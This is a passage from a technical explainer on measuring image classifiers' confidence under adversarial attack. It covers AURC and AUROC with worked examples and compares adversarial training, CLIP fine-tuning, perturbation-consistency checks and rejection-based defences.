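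4. Repeat this at several budgets, with over-confidence and under-confidence attacks among the methods, and adapt each attack to the classifier under test.

Jalal and colleagues attacked real CelebA photographs with PGD and FGSM, so they had the images needed to test the classifier's confidence under attack, but they report only accuracy.

For step 3, researchers borrow two measures from selective classification, in which a system answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage. For n images sorted from most to least confident, it is

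AURC = (1/n) Σ (errors among the k most confident images) / k, for k from 1 to n.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for a useless one.

Suppose a classifier labels five images and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risks at the five levels of coverage are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is their mean, 19.7%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 83.3%. The table adds two other classifiers.

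| Answers, most confident first | Accuracy | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 60% | 19.7% | 83.3% |
| right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong | 40% | 28.7% | 100% |
| wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 60% | 71.3% | 0% |

The second classifier ranks its answers perfectly but has a higher AURC than the first because it makes more mistakes. The third is as accurate as the first but is most confident when it is wrong. AURC therefore depends on both accuracy and ranking, while AUROC depends only on ranking, so reporting both makes sense.

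With two classes, temperature affects neither measure, because it doesn't change how the images rank by confidence. A defence that had only rescaled the logits would get the same scores as the original classifier on the same attacked images. With more classes, changing the temperature can reorder some images, so the check is less exact.

### What happens to adversarially trained classifiers

The largest comparison of this kind is by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They trained classifiers with six existing methods and one of their own, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), and repeated each training run three times. The table gives average results for a large network on CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. AutoAttack is a widely used set of attacks that needs no tuning.

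| Training | Images | Accuracy | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Unaltered | 85.11% | 3.40% | 86.78% |
| Standard adversarial training | PGD, 100 steps | 54.42% | 23.62% | 77.69% |
| Standard adversarial training | AutoAttack | 51.63% | 15.44% | 97.49% |
| EV-AT | Unaltered | 88.16% | 2.78% | 85.68% |
| EV-AT | PGD, 100 steps | 58.67% | 19.93% | 79.06% |
| EV-AT | AutoAttack | 55.38% | 13.39% | 96.98% |

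Under PGD, the AURC of standard adversarial training rose by about 20 percentage points. Much of this rise would have occurred even with a perfect confidence ranking, because the classifier made more mistakes. For an error rate of r, a perfect ranking gives an AURC of r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 1.2% for the unaltered images and 12.5% under PGD. The rest reflects imperfect ranking, and the 9-point drop in AUROC confirms that confidence became less informative.

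This fits the finding by Ledda and colleagues. Adversarial training can limit how far an attacker shifts a classifier's uncertainty, but the remaining shifts can still be large enough to make the classifier more confident in many wrong answers than in right ones.

Accuracy is lower in the AutoAttack rows than in the PGD rows, but AUROC is close to perfect. This is probably because AutoAttack's standard program returns an altered image only if it has changed the label. The wrong answers then come from altered images, while the right answers come from the original photographs, on which confidence is high. Step 1 therefore keeps the altered copies of images whose labels the attack fails to change. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2021), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues found AutoAttack strong enough to measure ordinary accuracy under attack, but much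 less reliable once a classifier could reject images. Attacks that maximised the margin of a wrong class over the right one gave better estimates.

For a study of softening, the TRADES results matter more than those for the new method, because the TRADES KL penalty resembles the one in the CelebA defence. On unaltered images, TRADES had an accuracy of 84.53%, almost the same as standard adversarial training, but its AUROC was 79.90%, about 7 points lower. Under PGD, the two methods had nearly equal AUROCs, at 77.68% and 77.69%. TRADES confidence was therefore less informative on unaltered images and no more informative under attack. The penalty may not be the only cause, but the difference is a good reason to check AUROC after any training that pulls outputs together.

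Sournac and colleagues found only a weak relationship between accuracy under attack and the quality of uncertainty estimates. In another set of runs, three of the existing methods could answer between 18% and 26% of images attacked by AutoAttack if 5% of their answers were allowed to be wrong.

### Training on evidence

EV-AT replaces the usual probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes both the class probabilities and how much evidence supports them. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α₁, α₂ and so on, and dividing each parameter by their sum, S, gives the class probabilities. Parameters of 9 and 1 give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and so do 90 and 10, but S is ten times as large in the second case.

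At every training step, an attack searches for the image alteration that most changes the logarithms of these parameters. The training loss penalises that change as well as mistakes on the unaltered images. This is meant to keep both the probabilities and the total evidence steady under attack.

EV-AT had the lowest AURC of the seven methods under PGD, but this overstates how much better its uncertainty estimates are. Higher accuracy alone would produce about two-thirds of its 3.7-point lead over standard adversarial training if both methods ranked their predictions perfectly by confidence. EV-AT's AUROC was only 1.4 points higher than standard adversarial training's under attack, and slightly lower on unaltered images.

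Part of the advantage also comes from how EV-AT scores uncertainty. Sournac and colleagues checked this by ranking every method's answers by entropy and comparing the methods on AUGRC, a variant of AURC that divides accepted errors by the number of all images instead of accepted ones. With one type of data augmentation, this cut EV-AT's lead over the best existing method under PGD from 0.64 points to 0.27. An evaluator comparing a classifier before and after a change should likewise use the same uncertainty formula for both versions.

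### When an attack makes a classifier more certain

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that attacks on images often make CLIP less uncertain rather than more. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog", so it can work with classes it wasn't specifically trained on. On CIFAR-10, attacks that changed each colour value by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale could leave CLIP less uncertain than it was about the unaltered images. Lu and colleagues report the same trend on multiple datasets.

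Their remedy, uncertainty-calibrated adversarial fine-tuning (UCAT), also uses a Dirichlet distribution. CLIP scores the similarity between an image and each description from −1 to 1. UCAT adds 1 to this score, divides by 0.07 and raises e to the power of the result, which gives a Dirichlet parameter for each class. It then trains CLIP's image encoder using an objective with two terms. One rewards the correct label on attacked images, and the other is the KL divergence from the attacked image's Dirichlet distribution to the unaltered image's.

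The direction of this divergence matters a great deal. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets for the chosen version and two alternatives.

| Quantity that training keeps steady | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet distribution, attacked image first in the KL | 54.17% | 30.58% |
| Dirichlet distribution, unaltered image first in the KL | 36.72% | 24.36% |
| Ordinary class probabilities, attacked image first in the KL | 45.05% | 28.80% |

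The original CLIP was correct on 64.45% of the unaltered images, so even the best version was 10 points less accurate on them. Lu and colleagues also report that, under attacks twice as strong, their defence had a lower calibration error than the earlier ones and its uncertainty was better at identifying mistakes.

UCAT's second term makes the model's output on an attacked image resemble its output on the unaltered image, which counteracts the false certainty that attacks create. It doesn't directly train the model to be less confident when it is wrong. If CLIP classifies a photograph with high confidence and an attack still changes the label, a similar level of evidence for the new label would make the mistake a confident one.

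### Testing whether a prediction survives small changes

If confidence is unreliable under attack, one alternative is to alter the input slightly and check whether the prediction stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* with six mild changes: rotation, brightness, contrast, blur, random noise and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the mean of two numbers, the share of changes that leave the label the same and 1 minus the average change in confidence.

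On unaltered images, the score was worse than ordinary confidence at detecting mistakes in every family of models. For one family of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower, although it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let the margin be the gap between the two highest logits. For the label to change, the top logit must fall and another must rise by amounts that together cover the margin. If these movements are a and b, then a + b is at most √2 × √(a² + b²), so

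margin ≤ √2 × (size of the change in the logits),

where the size is the square root of the summed squared changes. With a margin of 3, for instance, a change of size 2 can't flip the label, because 2√2 is only 2.83. A prediction's stability thus depends on its margin, which the original output already shows, and on how far the logits move. Among images with similar margins, the size of that movement identified mistakes with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than chance.

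The result reversed under attack. Kalita and Singh used AUROC to measure how well each score separated unaltered images from attacked ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones. When PGD could change each colour value by up to 2 on the 0–255 scale, consistency had an AUROC of 83% and confidence had one of 37%. An AUROC below 50% means the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the unaltered ones, as Lu and colleagues observed with CLIP. Rejecting images with low confidence would then remove more of the unaltered images than the attacked ones.

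An attacker who knows about the check can also penalise unstable predictions during the search. Kalita and Singh found that this evades the check but makes the attack succeed much less often. They also found a medical dataset on which many wrong predictions were stable. A softened classifier could have the same problem, because training it to give similar outputs on nearby images might also stabilise its mistakes. Users therefore have to retest the check on the defended classifier before relying on it.

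### Earlier attempts to reject attacked images

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), published in 2020, took softening much further by training a network to give adversarial examples very low confidence, so that a threshold could reject them. In effect, it tried to extend the uncertain region to every input an attacker could produce.

When Addepalli and colleagues tested CCAT on CIFAR-10, it rejected 78.6% of images after random noise had changed their colour values by just 1 on the 0–255 scale. An ordinarily trained network labelled 92.4% of the same images correctly. Yet CCAT accepted 36.5% of adversarial examples with changes of up to 3, under an attack that its own developers had designed. Attacks with changes of up to 8 could get every image rejected, which is the goal of an under-confidence attack.

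Addepalli and colleagues proposed a milder method, feature-level stochastic smoothing. It adds random noise to a network's internal features 100 times, takes the most common resulting label, and rejects the image if that label has too few votes. To compare methods fairly, they set each method's rejection threshold so that it rejected no more than 10% of the unaltered images that the network had labelled correctly. They then combined six attacks and counted the images that the classifier accepted and labelled correctly under every attack, as well as those it accepted with a wrong label under at least one.

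| Method | Accepted and always right | Accepted and wrong at least once | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.99% | 42.00% | 51.15% |
| Adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights | 44.06% | 39.05% | 53.01% |
| Feature-level smoothing | 43.16% | 33.69% | 56.16% |

The last column is the first count divided by the sum of the two. Feature-level smoothing has the highest accuracy on this measure because it rejects more mistakes, but it doesn't get more images right. An attacker could still get a confident wrong answer on a third of all images. Sournac and colleagues did not include feature-level smoothing or CCAT in their 2026 comparison, so it is unclear how the two rank against newer training methods.
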